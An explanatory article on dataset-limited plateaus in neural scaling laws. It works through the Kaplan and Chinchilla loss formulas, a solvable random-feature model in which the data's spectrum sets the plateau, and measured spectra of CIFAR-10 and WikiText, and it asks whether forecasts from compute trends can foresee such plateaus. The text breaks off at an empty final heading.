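# Dataset-limited plateaus in neural scaling laws, and whether forecasts based on compute trends can anticipate them

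## What scaling laws predict, and four reasons why a loss curve flattens

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to build it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes those values step by step until the function predicts a set of examples well. Over many orders of magnitude, the error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, examples and computing power ("compute"). A developer can therefore train a few cheap models, fit a curve, and estimate how good an expensive model will be. Outsiders can also forecast AI progress from the amount of compute that companies are likely to buy. Such a forecast goes wrong if the curve stops falling, which can happen for several unrelated reasons.

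### Test loss and log-perplexity

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 1.39 if the probability is 0.25 and zero if the probability is 1. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. On text that the model did not see in training, it is the test loss. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

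*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) stresses that prediction in this sense is equivalent to compression. A token with a probability of one quarter takes two bits to store, and a more likely token takes fewer. The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains the model on tasks such as writing code. Loss values depend on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens, so losses measured on different text are not comparable.

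### What tenfold more data buys

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the paper that made scaling laws widely known. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one large model on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the test loss ceased to fall. The results fitted a power law in the number of tokens D:

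L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

Here D_c is a constant, about 5.4 × 10^13 tokens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = 0.095 log D_c − 0.095 log D, so plotting L against D on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a slope of −0.095.

Ten times more data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80. The formula gives a loss of 2.60 at 2.3 billion tokens and 2.09 at 23 billion. Two more tenfold increases would lower it to 1.68 and then 1.35. The percentage gain is the same each time, but the absolute gain shrinks from 0.51 to 0.41 to 0.33. Halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data. On ordinary axes, the curve therefore seems to flatten from the start, even when the formula holds. The sign of a plateau is a departure from the straight line that the formula gives on logarithmic axes.

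### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Data and model size matter together, and Kaplan and colleagues joined them in one formula, with N for the number of parameters:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(a_N / a_D) + D_c / D ]^a_D

The first term in the brackets is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when the dataset is too small. As N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and only the data law remains. The joint fit gave an a_N of 0.076 and an a_D of 0.103, and this a_D differs slightly from the value fitted for data alone. The formula has no constant term, so the loss approaches zero as N and D both grow. Its authors knew that this could not be literally true of language.

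Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the constant. They trained over 400 models and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla formula, after the large model they built to test their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

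The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model that used a similar amount of compute, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Gopher was mainly short of data. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on its 300 billion tokens would have reached a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

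The letter D means slightly different things in the two formulas. For Kaplan and colleagues, it is the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a training run passes over it. For Hoffmann and colleagues, it is the number of tokens processed, on the assumption that there is enough data for the model to see fresh text throughout. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, accordingly treats data-infinite and data-limited scaling as separate regimes. The constants also deserve some caution. The Chinchilla formula describes its own runs well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse as the target run gets larger.

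Compute enters through an approximation that both groups used:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Each token requires about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six models, and the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

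The groups disagreed over how to divide C between model size and data. With ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run proceeds. The earlier work had not matched this schedule to the length of each run. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, growth in compute requires much more text than the 2020 paper implied.

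### The spectrum of a dataset

Neither formula explains why the loss should follow a power law. One popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses, is that the power law is already in the data. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs also follow one, in a sense that takes some linear algebra to define.

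In a large collection of photographs, when one pixel is brighter than its average, the pixel next to it usually is too. Covariance measures this tendency as the average product of the two pixels' deviations from their means. If each pixel has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the covariance matrix is a two-by-two table with 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 in the other two places. Each photograph can be plotted as a point, with the left pixel's brightness on one axis and the right pixel's on the other. The points form a long, thin cloud along the plot's diagonal. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the variances along the cloud's own axes, which are 1.9 along its length, where both pixels brighten together, and 0.1 across its width, where they differ. The long axis therefore accounts for 95 percent of the variance.

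A full image has as many eigenvalues as pixels, and the spectrum lists them from largest to smallest. The largest belong to broad patterns, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and the smallest to fine detail. In natural images the eigenvalue of rank i falls roughly as i^−(1 + alpha), where alpha is the spectral exponent, so the sum of the eigenvalues beyond rank k shrinks roughly as k^−alpha. If a learner picked up the directions in order of size, its error would fall as a power law for that reason alone. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) turns this idea into an exactly solvable model, in which the loss plateaus because the power law in the spectrum has a finite extent.

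It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that linear models with squared error are rather far from next-token prediction with cross-entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) does give some evidence for the general idea. It predicts exponents from two measured properties of text: how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. These predictions agree well with the exponents of small transformers (the standard design for language models) on two text collections.

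### Four causes of a flat line

If the dataset stays at one billion tokens while the model grows, the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.96 for 100 million parameters, 2.79 for one billion and 2.75 for ten billion. It predicts that no model, however large, will get below 2.74. This fixed-dataset plateau also appeared in their training runs. On small datasets, the loss stopped improving with model size and the models began to overfit, meaning that they learned accidental patterns in the training text that do not recur elsewhere. More data lowers the plateau. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to keep overfitting from raising its loss.

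More data of the same kind does not always help. If a program draws faces from the positions of fifty sliders, its pictures vary in only fifty independent directions, whether there are a million of them or a billion. Once a network has learned what every slider does, it can learn more only from a richer source. Maloney and colleagues call the number of such directions the size of the latent space. In their theory, the usual scaling appears only when this number is much larger than both the number of examples and the number of parameters. They wrote in 2022 that experiments with large language models had not yet gone beyond the regime where this scaling appears.

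Irreducible loss comes from unpredictability in the text. "I really like" can continue with "chocolate", "tea" or "him", and no amount of training could make a model certain which comes next. The Chinchilla formula represents this loss as E, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines the loss above E as reducible. In principle, subtracting E can help distinguish irreducible loss from an exhausted source. On logarithmic axes, a constant floor bends the curve of total loss, but the reducible loss still follows a straight line. If the source has run out of structure, the reducible loss also stops following a straight line. In practice, E usually has to be estimated from a fit to the same curve. It also varies with the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and gets an implied floor of about 1.87 instead of 1.69, although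 part of the gap may come from forcing the two exponents to be equal.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 where the loss would level off. Under their rule for allocating compute, data grow slowly as compute increases, so their compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than their data law permits for that much text. The two laws cross at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that 1.7 was roughly the entropy of language. The later estimate of 1.69 is weak confirmation, because it came from different text and because the crossing depended on the allocation rule that Hoffmann and colleagues overturned. If data grow as the square root of compute, the data law falls almost parallel to the compute law, and there is much less reason to expect a crossing there.

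A benchmark can go flat while the loss is still falling. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so scores can't exceed 100 percent. A model that improves from 98 to 99 percent has halved its errors but gained only one point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Conversely, a commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites experiments in which performance on other tasks kept improving as the loss approached its constant.

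### What a compute trend leaves out

Forecasters typically plot loss or score against compute or time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), for example, plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models against their release dates. Raschka wished for a version of the same plot with training compute on the axis. That would help, but training runs with very different model sizes N and dataset sizes D can use the same compute, C ≈ 6ND. The Chinchilla formula predicts that giving Gopher ten times more compute would lower its loss by about 0.03 if all of the increase went to a larger model, and by about 0.09 if it were split evenly between model and data. Forecasters who extend a trend line through past models assume, usually without saying so, that data will keep growing alongside compute as it did before.

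When they do not, the curve flattens. It also flattens if the source has no more structure to learn, if the loss is close to E, or if the vertical axis shows scores on a test that models have nearly mastered. The chart looks the same in all four cases, but the first calls for more text, the second for a richer source, and the fourth for a harder test, while the third has no remedy. The earlier part of the curve may not show that a plateau is coming. Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* lists a 2022 finding by Caballero and colleagues that breaks in scaling trends are hard to predict from smaller-scale data.

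Some of the missing information is easy to get. A developer can count its tokens, and a benchmark's maximum score is public from the day it is released. E and the extent of a spectrum are harder, because forecasters have to estimate them from the data or from small training runs before the plateau. The open questions are which of these limits anyone can know in advance, and how wrong a forecast is if it extrapolates compute without them.

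## A solvable model in which the data's spectrum sets the plateau

A scaling model is solvable if a calculation gives its test loss for any model size N and dataset size D, without any training runs. Maloney and colleagues built one in 2022 by replacing text with artificial data whose spectrum they could choose, and the neural network with a form of linear regression. The loss in their model has the same power law and plateau as the joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models. The model also covers the case in which the source has no more structure to learn, where the loss does not flatten.

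### Artificial data, a linear teacher and random features

Each example starts as M random numbers, which the learner never sees directly. M is the latent dimension. In a program that draws faces from the positions of fifty sliders, M would be fifty. The numbers are independent of each other, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of the i-th number is

λ_i = λ_1 / i^(1 + alpha)

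With an alpha of 1, the second number has a quarter of the first one's variance and the hundredth has a ten-thousandth. These variances are the eigenvalues of the source, so its spectrum is a power law that ends at rank M.

A "teacher" then labels each example with the number that the learner has to predict, which is a weighted sum of all M latent numbers. The weights are random but the same for every example, so there is a fixed rule to learn. Some versions of the model also add random noise to the training labels. Maloney and colleagues let the label depend on every latent number so that the task gets harder as M grows, which they consider necessary for imitating text prediction.

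The learner receives N features of each example, each a fixed random mixture of the M latent numbers. Its prediction is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Training sets only these N coefficients, so N is also the number of trained parameters. The method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on D training examples plus a constant gamma times the sum of the squared coefficients. This added penalty limits overfitting by keeping the coefficients small. An explicit formula gives the best coefficients. The test loss is half the average squared error on new examples from the same source, with noise-free labels.

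### Why the feature map has to be nonlinear

A real network receives a fixed number of inputs, such as the pixel values of a photograph, rather than latent numbers. It often computes many more features from these inputs. Whether the extra features are useful depends on how the network computes them.

Suppose that an input x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that 2x serves as a second feature. The three possible points, (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (1, 2), lie on a straight line, so the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are about 3.33 and 0. No linear map can increase the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because each new feature is a weighted sum of the existing inputs. If a linear map turns 3,072 pixel values into 10,000 features, at least 6,928 of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

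Now let the second feature be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is common in neural networks. The points become (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a bent line, and the eigenvalues are about 0.85 and 0.04. The second eigenvalue is small but not zero, so a regression can use the second direction to fit functions that no multiple of x could fit.

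Maloney and colleagues tried both kinds of map on 15,000 small photographs with 3,072 input values each. The linear map did not change the length of the power law in the spectrum. Random mixtures followed by a ReLU lengthened it, and using more features lengthened it further. The ReLU also lowered alpha slightly, which reduces performance somewhat for a given N and D. They conjecture that better network designs preserve the power law better. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) has since analysed how such spectra change under random mixtures and nonlinear functions.

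The number of features, N, and the number of examples, D, both limit how long the power law can become. The covariance matrix of N features has only N eigenvalues, and D examples can spread out in at most D directions, however many features each has. The usable length is therefore at most the smaller of N and D.

An exact calculation with a ReLU is difficult, so Maloney and colleagues used a model that starts from a latent space larger than N and maps it linearly to a smaller set of features, rather than expanding a small set of inputs into many nonlinear ones. The features still have a power-law spectrum whose length is the smaller of N and D. The model reproduces the property that matters for the loss, but it fails in one respect that becomes important when the training data leave something out.

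### How the spectral exponent becomes the exponent of the loss

The loss depends on which examples, mixtures and teacher weights happen to come up, so Maloney and colleagues calculated its average over all of them. They used random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers. The result is accurate when N, D and M are all large, and in their simulations it held down to about ten examples or features. With no ridge penalty, no label noise, and N and D both smaller than M, the average loss is

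L = (s / 2M) × R(N) / (1 − N/D) if N is smaller than D

L = (s / 2M) × R(D) / (1 − D/N) if D is smaller than N

Here s is a constant that sets the size of the teacher's weights, and R(n) is the part of the latent variance that the learner misses when it has only n features or n examples. R depends on the scarcer of the two. The more plentiful one appears only in the denominator, which approaches 1 as the gap between them widens.

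R(n) is the solution of an equation that can be written as

n = sum over i from 1 to M of λ_i / (λ_i + R(n)/n)

Each term in the sum is close to 1 if λ_i is far above the threshold R(n)/n, and close to 0 if λ_i is far below it. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions whose variance exceeds the threshold. For the count to equal n, the threshold has to be near the n-th eigenvalue, which is proportional to n^−(1 + alpha). R(n) is n times the threshold, so it is proportional to n^−alpha. The exponent of the spectrum therefore determines the exponent of the loss.

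In the full solution, R(n) is about 2.47 λ_1/n for an alpha of 1 and n far below M. A learner that could choose the n directions with the largest variance would have a loss of about λ_1/n. Random mixtures therefore make the loss about two and a half times larger, but it still falls in proportion to 1/n.

Data without a power law behave differently, a contrast Maloney and colleagues summarize as "power-law in, power-law out". They also solved a simpler case, in which every direction has the same variance and the learner sees the directions themselves. Each new example then reveals one more direction. The loss is proportional to the number of directions still unseen, so it has halved once there are half as many examples as directions.

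The denominators in the loss formula cause a spike where N equals D. At that point the learner has just enough coefficients to reproduce every training label exactly, and it does so by fitting accidents of the sample. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the spike. Maloney and colleagues found that their simulations with the best penalty then fit

L = L_0 × [ (1/N + 1/D)^alpha − (1/M)^alpha ]

where L_0 is a constant. They arrived at this form by matching it to simulations, because they could not work out the best penalty analytically. Zhang (2024), in *Full solution to the neural scaling law model*, extended the calculation to any penalty and obtained an analytical account of the best one.

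In the fitted form, 1/N represents the shortage of features and 1/D the shortage of examples. The M term appears because the source is finite. When M is far larger than N and D, this term is negligible and the form reduces to Kaplan and colleagues' formula with equal exponents for N and D.

### Why N and D should grow in equal proportion

Without label noise, the loss stays the same if N, the number of features, and D, the number of training examples, are swapped. The training features are the product of two random matrices, one with N rows of mixing weights and one with D columns of latent values, and transposing this product exchanges the roles of N and D.

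Neither N nor D should therefore be much larger than the other. If alpha is 1, M is very large, and a budget fixes the product of N and D at 10^8, then 10^4 features and 10^4 examples give a loss of 2 × 10^−4 in units of L_0. With 10^3 features and 10^5 examples, the loss is about 10^−3, five times higher, and the reverse split gives the same loss. Maloney and colleagues give an intuitive reason, which is that each additional example makes roughly one more direction learnable, and the learner needs one more feature to represent it.

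This agrees with the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues to increase parameters and tokens by the same factor. The theory concerns only whether the ratio of tokens to parameters should stay constant, not what it should be (Chinchilla's was 20). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the symmetry comes from the way the model is built, and power laws alone do not guarantee it. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) solves a different model, in which the exponent for examples equals the exponent for parameters divided by 1 + alpha_1, where alpha_1 is one of the model's constants. If alpha_1 is positive, the dataset has to grow faster than the parameter count to keep the shortages of data and parameters in balance.

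### A counting example for the fixed-dataset plateau

A rough count shows how the plateau arises. It is a heuristic and not part of the exact solution. Let the eigenvalues be 1/i^2, so that alpha is 1, and let the spectrum have no end. Assume that the learner masters the n directions with the largest variance and learns nothing about the others, where n is the smaller of N and D. The variance left over is

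1/(n + 1)^2 + 1/(n + 2)^2 + ... ≈ 1/n

With the dataset fixed at 10^4 examples, the remainder is 10^−3 for a model with 10^3 features and 10^−4 for one with 10^4. With 10^6 features it is still 10^−4, because the other 990,000 features concern directions that the examples do not determine. The fitted formula smooths this abrupt transition to the plateau, giving 1.1 × 10^−3, 2 × 10^−4 and 1.01 × 10^−4 for the same three models, in units of L_0.

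A forecaster with results only for the models with 10, 100 and 1,000 features would have seen the loss fall nine- to tenfold at each step. Extending that trend to 10^6 features gives a predicted loss of about 10^−6, which is too low by a factor of 100. Knowing that the dataset has 10^4 examples and will not grow is enough to avoid this error, even without knowing where the spectrum ends.

The size of the error depends heavily on alpha. If alpha were 0.095, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for data, the same hundredfold shortage of examples would raise the loss by a factor of only about 1.55. When the power law is shallow, a forecaster who misses the plateau makes a small error in predicting the loss but a large error in estimating how much data it would take to remove the plateau.

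### What the loss does at the latent dimension

So far M has been too large to matter. Suppose instead that the source has only M = 10^5 directions. The learner cannot miss any directions beyond M, so the heuristic remainder becomes 1/n − 1/M, which is zero at n = M. The table compares this case with a source that has infinitely many directions, and with test data that include directions beyond those in the training source.

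| Smaller of N and D | Source without end | Source ends at 10^5, test data from the same source | Source ends at 10^5, test data continue beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^−3 | 9.9 × 10^−4 | 10^−3 |
| 10^4 | 10^−4 | 9 × 10^−5 | 10^−4 |
| 5 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^−5 | 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| 9 × 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 1.1 × 10^−5 |
| 10^5 | 10^−5 | 0 | 10^−5 |
| 10^6 | 10^−6 | 0 | 10^−5 |

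When the test data come from the same source, the loss near M falls faster than the power law and reaches zero instead of flattening.

The exact model behaves the same way. Maloney and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 latent directions (M) and 2,000 or 4,000 features. The loss followed its power law at first, then fell sharply as the number of examples (D) approached 1,000. Close to that point, the formula makes the loss proportional to 1 − D/M. The loss reaches zero at D = M because the teacher has only M weights, and M noise-free examples give enough equations to determine them exactly.

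This also requires enough features. If N stays below M, the loss levels off at a value set by N, however many examples there are. By the symmetry between N and D, the loss of a learner with more than M examples drops to zero as N reaches M.

Noise in the training labels changes the picture, because M equations with errors in them no longer determine the weights exactly. If N exceeds M and there is no ridge penalty, the noise adds the following to the loss, where v is the variance of the noise:

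(v/2) × [ alpha + 1 / (M/D − 1) ] if D is smaller than M

(v/2) × 1 / (D/M − 1) if D is larger than M

When D is well below M, the noise adds about alpha times v/2 to the loss. This addition grows without limit as D approaches M, so the loss spikes there. Beyond M, more examples average the noise away, and the addition is about v/18 at ten times M and v/198 at a hundred times M. The best ridge penalty removes the spike. With that penalty, the loss in Maloney and colleagues' simulation with noise, where alpha was 2.33, passed smoothly from falling as D^−alpha to falling as 1/D. They stress that their formula for this transition is an ad hoc fit.

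The new exponent is 1 whatever alpha was, so progress slows after the crossing if alpha was above 1 and speeds up if it was below 1. With an alpha of 0.095, ten times more data removes about a fifth of the loss before the crossing and nine tenths afterwards. Maloney and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language, because their calculation assumes that noise is independent from one example to the next.

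Maloney and colleagues use "breakdown" only for what happens at M, where the source itself runs out and the old formula fails because the loss is lower than it predicts. They point out that other researchers use the word for the ordinary change from power law to plateau. The two are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract attributes the plateau to the finite extent of the power law in the data's spectrum. This accurately describes the fixed-dataset plateau, in which a limited D cuts the spectrum of the features short, but not the breakdown at M. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of the breakdown at M in the language models of 2022.

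### When the test data are broader than the training source

A source that runs out does cause a plateau if the test data vary in directions absent from the training data. In the face-drawing example, testing the network on photographs of real people would do this. The last column of the table assumes that the test data have the endless 1/i^2 spectrum while the training source stops at M = 10^5 directions. The directions beyond M add 1/M, or 10^−5, to the remainder at every size. Up to n = M, this exactly cancels the correction for a finite source, so the loss follows a clean power law until that point and then stays at 10^−5.

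This is the worst case for a forecaster because the earlier losses are identical to those of an unlimited source, so no analysis of them could reveal the plateau. The loss predicted for 10^6 would be too low by a factor of ten. More examples from the same source would not help either.

Maloney and colleagues produced a related plateau when they used their artificial data as the input of a small network. They mixed 20,000 latent directions down to 784 inputs and computed 20,000 ReLU features from these. The ReLU lengthened the power law in the spectrum, as it does with photographs, but the loss stopped falling once there were more than 784 examples, because the labels depended on latent directions that the mixing had discarded and that no function of the 784 inputs could recover. The stand-in for a nonlinear network fails in this case. When they ran the same kind of network on real images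 of handwritten sevens and nines, which also have 784 pixels, the loss kept falling along its power law well beyond 784 examples.

A longer spectrum therefore lowers the loss only if the additional directions carry information about the labels, and the eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine whether they do.

### Whether M would show in advance

Maloney and colleagues suggest measuring M for language by fitting the loss formula with and without the M term and checking which version predicts better. This would be harder than it sounds. In the fitted formula, the M term is a constant that lowers the loss by the same amount for every N and D. Real language also has an irreducible loss E, a constant that raises it. A curve fit sees only the sum,

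E − L_0 / M^alpha

and cannot tell a low E from a higher E combined with a finite M. The exact solution does contain a further term that changes with D/M, but it is nearly constant until D is a sizeable fraction of M.

Under the heuristic, a forecast fitted to small n could misplace the floor. For the source with 10^5 directions, with an irreducible loss of 10^−4 added to the test loss and noise in the training labels ignored, the total loss is 1.09 × 10^−3 at n = 10^3 and 1.9 × 10^−4 at n = 10^4. Both values fit 1/n plus a constant of 9 × 10^−5, so a forecaster would place the floor there. In fact the total loss levels off at 10^−4, because the reducible part reaches zero at n = 10^5. The error is only about 10 percent here, but it grows if M is smaller or alpha is lower.

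Estimating how many dimensions the data appear to have provides information about alpha but hardly any about M, where the spectrum ends. A common way to estimate this intrinsic dimension, d, is to add more examples and see how quickly the average distance between nearest neighbours shrinks, since it falls as D^(−1/d). In simulations with 3,000 latent directions, Maloney and colleagues found a d of about 12/alpha, or 12 for an alpha of 1, and changing M made no visible difference. Most of the variance is in the first few directions, and these determine how close together the points lie. Photographs and text can therefore have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels or tokens, as researchers often assume, and still fit this theory, which needs M to be larger than everything else.

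### What the model leaves out

The features in this model are random and fixed, whereas a real network adjusts its features to the task during training. Because the model reproduces the power law and the plateau anyway, Maloney and colleagues think feature learning is probably not essential to either. It could still change the exponent and the number of useful directions. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that it improves scaling on hard tasks, which lie outside the set of functions that the network's initial features can represent, but leaves the exponents unchanged on easier tasks.

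The model also doesn't include compute as a variable. Its formula for the best coefficients gives the result of training to completion, so Maloney and colleagues describe it as having effectively infinite compute. It can show how a shortage of parameters compares with a shortage of data, but not the effect of stopping training early to save money.

To compare the solvable model with a compute trend, a forecaster needs a rule from outside it, such as C ≈ 6ND for language models. If N and D grow equally and stay far below M, the loss falls as C^(−alpha/2). With an alpha of 1, ten times more compute lowers the loss by a factor of about 3.2. If the data run out at some size D, all further compute goes into N, and the loss levels off at L_0/D^alpha. The compute trend before that point contains no information about the size at which the data will run out.

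Later theories also model the training process. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2024) analyse a solvable model that learns step by step and sees each example only once. This lets them express loss as a function of compute and identify several phases of compute-optimal scaling. However, they assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so the model cannot show the plateau caused by a fixed dataset.

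## Whether real images and text have a spectrum that ends

A curve fitted to the loss can hardly distinguish a finite M from irreducible loss until training is close to M, so an earlier warning would have to come from the data themselves. In principle, a forecaster could compute the eigenvalues of a sample of photographs or text, without training a model, and see where the power law stops. Maloney and colleagues did this for one collection of each. In both, the sample size and the format of the data determined where the power law stopped.

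### The spectra of CIFAR-10 and WikiText

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, for a total of 3,072 input values. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors rated good or featured. Text has no pixel values, so Maloney and colleagues replaced each token with its embedding, the list of 768 numbers that stands for that token inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

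In both collections, the eigenvalues follow a power law starting at about the tenth, then drop rapidly towards zero. The power law can extend from rank 10 to at most rank 3,072 for the photographs, a factor of about 300, and to at most rank 768 for the text, a factor of about 77.

The position of the drop depends on the measurement. With fewer samples than input values, the drop came near the number of samples, and adding samples moved it further out. Maloney and colleagues also fixed the sample at 3,072 photographs or 768 tokens and found that the power law grew longer as they used more of the input values. They presume that sharper versions of the same photographs would lengthen it further.

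Both effects arise because a spectrum cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than there are examples or features, however varied photographs are. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the limit is the 3,072 input values per image rather than the number of images. The measurement therefore suggests only that M is at least in the thousands for photographs and at least in the high hundreds for text. The lower bound for text is far below the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

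Nonlinear features avoid the limit on input values, but a ReLU can lengthen the power law even when the source has no more directions. Maloney and colleagues found that it did so in the same way for handwritten digits and for their own artificial data. Only the loss differed, levelling off for the artificial data but not for the digits. It too gave only a lower bound, because it was still falling when all 12,214 training images of sevens and nines had been used.

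The form of a curve is also hard to establish over a factor of 77. Maloney and colleagues point out that their account of the loss needs only an approximate power law, so the true form could be log-normal, for instance. This difference matters for forecasting because a log-normal spectrum can look straight over a short range and bend downwards further out.

Seeing M directions takes at least M examples, roughly as many as a learner needs to reach the limit, so a small sample cannot show where the spectrum ends. Before paying for a training run, a developer that already holds the whole dataset could in principle look for the end by testing whether new examples still add new directions. An exact check is infeasible at the scale of language models, because a table of the covariances between 1.4 trillion tokens would have about 2 × 10^24 entries.

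### Few dimensions, but no gap

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how many dimensions a dataset has. They sort the directions by variance, which the eigenvalues measure, and look for a gap. If fifty eigenvalues are large and the rest are tiny, the data probably have about fifty meaningful dimensions plus some noise. Neither CIFAR-10 nor WikiText has such a gap, and each further direction adds a little to the variance explained.

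Maloney and colleagues conclude that M and the intrinsic dimension of the data are different quantities, because only the spectral exponent alpha affected the intrinsic dimension in their simulations. Natural data are commonly believed to have a low intrinsic dimension. If M were the same quantity, and a photograph compressed to a few dozen numbers, M would be a few dozen and the loss should have stopped following a power law long ago.

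They connect this to an argument by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. A learner can predict a new example well if a similar one was in the training set, so the loss should fall as the nearest training example gets closer. Adding examples shortens this distance, but slowly if the data has many dimensions. The exponent of the loss should therefore be inversely proportional to the data's intrinsic dimension. For networks built from ReLUs, it is typically about 4 divided by that dimension. The exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language data would imply about 42 dimensions, or about 126 with the factor of 12 from the simulations instead of 4. Both are well below the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 embedding.

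Curvature can also give a dataset with few dimensions many nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose each picture shows one white dot in a row of 100 black pixels, with every position equally likely. One number, the dot's position, determines the whole picture, but the covariance matrix has 99 equal nonzero eigenvalues because the pictures lie along a path that keeps turning in new directions. Similarly, if a program draws faces from fifty sliders that move features across the picture, the covariance matrix of its pixels could have far more than fifty nonzero eigenvalues. Counting eigenvalues therefore does not necessarily give the number of controls, even when that number is known.

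### What the covariance matrix leaves out

A covariance matrix describes only how pairs of values vary together. Suppose someone breaks each photograph in a collection into waves of different widths and slides every wave sideways by a random distance. Each wave keeps its strength, so the covariance between pixels stays nearly the same, but the faces and trees disappear. Two collections can therefore have almost the same spectrum even if only one contains recognisable objects.

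The spectrum also does not describe the rule that connects inputs to labels. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which this rule is the only source of the power law. The inputs are white noise, with the same variance in every direction. The labels come from a teacher whose i-th feature has strength proportional to i^−g, where g is a constant above one half. The paper analyses two kinds of shallow network that adjust their features during training, unlike the solvable model, whose random features stay fixed.

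With noisy labels and the best penalty on large weights, the error falls as

n^−(1 − 1/(2g))

where n is an effective number of examples. For a g of 1, the exponent is 0.5. Measuring the spectrum of these inputs would have given no hint of it. Experiments with random walks on graphs point in a similar direction. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, the work in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law scaling on such data even though they contain no explicit power law.

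Defilippis and colleagues also found plateaus, but at the start of the curve. The error stays flat while there are too few examples to detect any of the teacher's features, or while the penalty is too strong for the sample size. In both cases more data end the plateau. If the penalty is too weak, the error can later rise to a peak when n is close to the number of inputs, then fall again. With the best penalty there is no peak. For a g of 1 and 1,000 inputs, the exponent is 0.5 until n reaches about a million, and 1 after that. The error falls faster once the data greatly outnumber the inputs, as it did in the solvable model with noisy labels and an alpha below 1.

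In the theory, the spectrum of the trained weights does not show how many features the network has left to learn. Learned features appear as large, separate eigenvalues, but noise hides the rest. When g is 1, a hundred times more data reveals about ten times more features, so the number visible depends on the sample. These formulas extend a theory beyond the range in which it has been proved, although simulations with up to 800 inputs agreed with them.

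### Rare subtasks and slow directions

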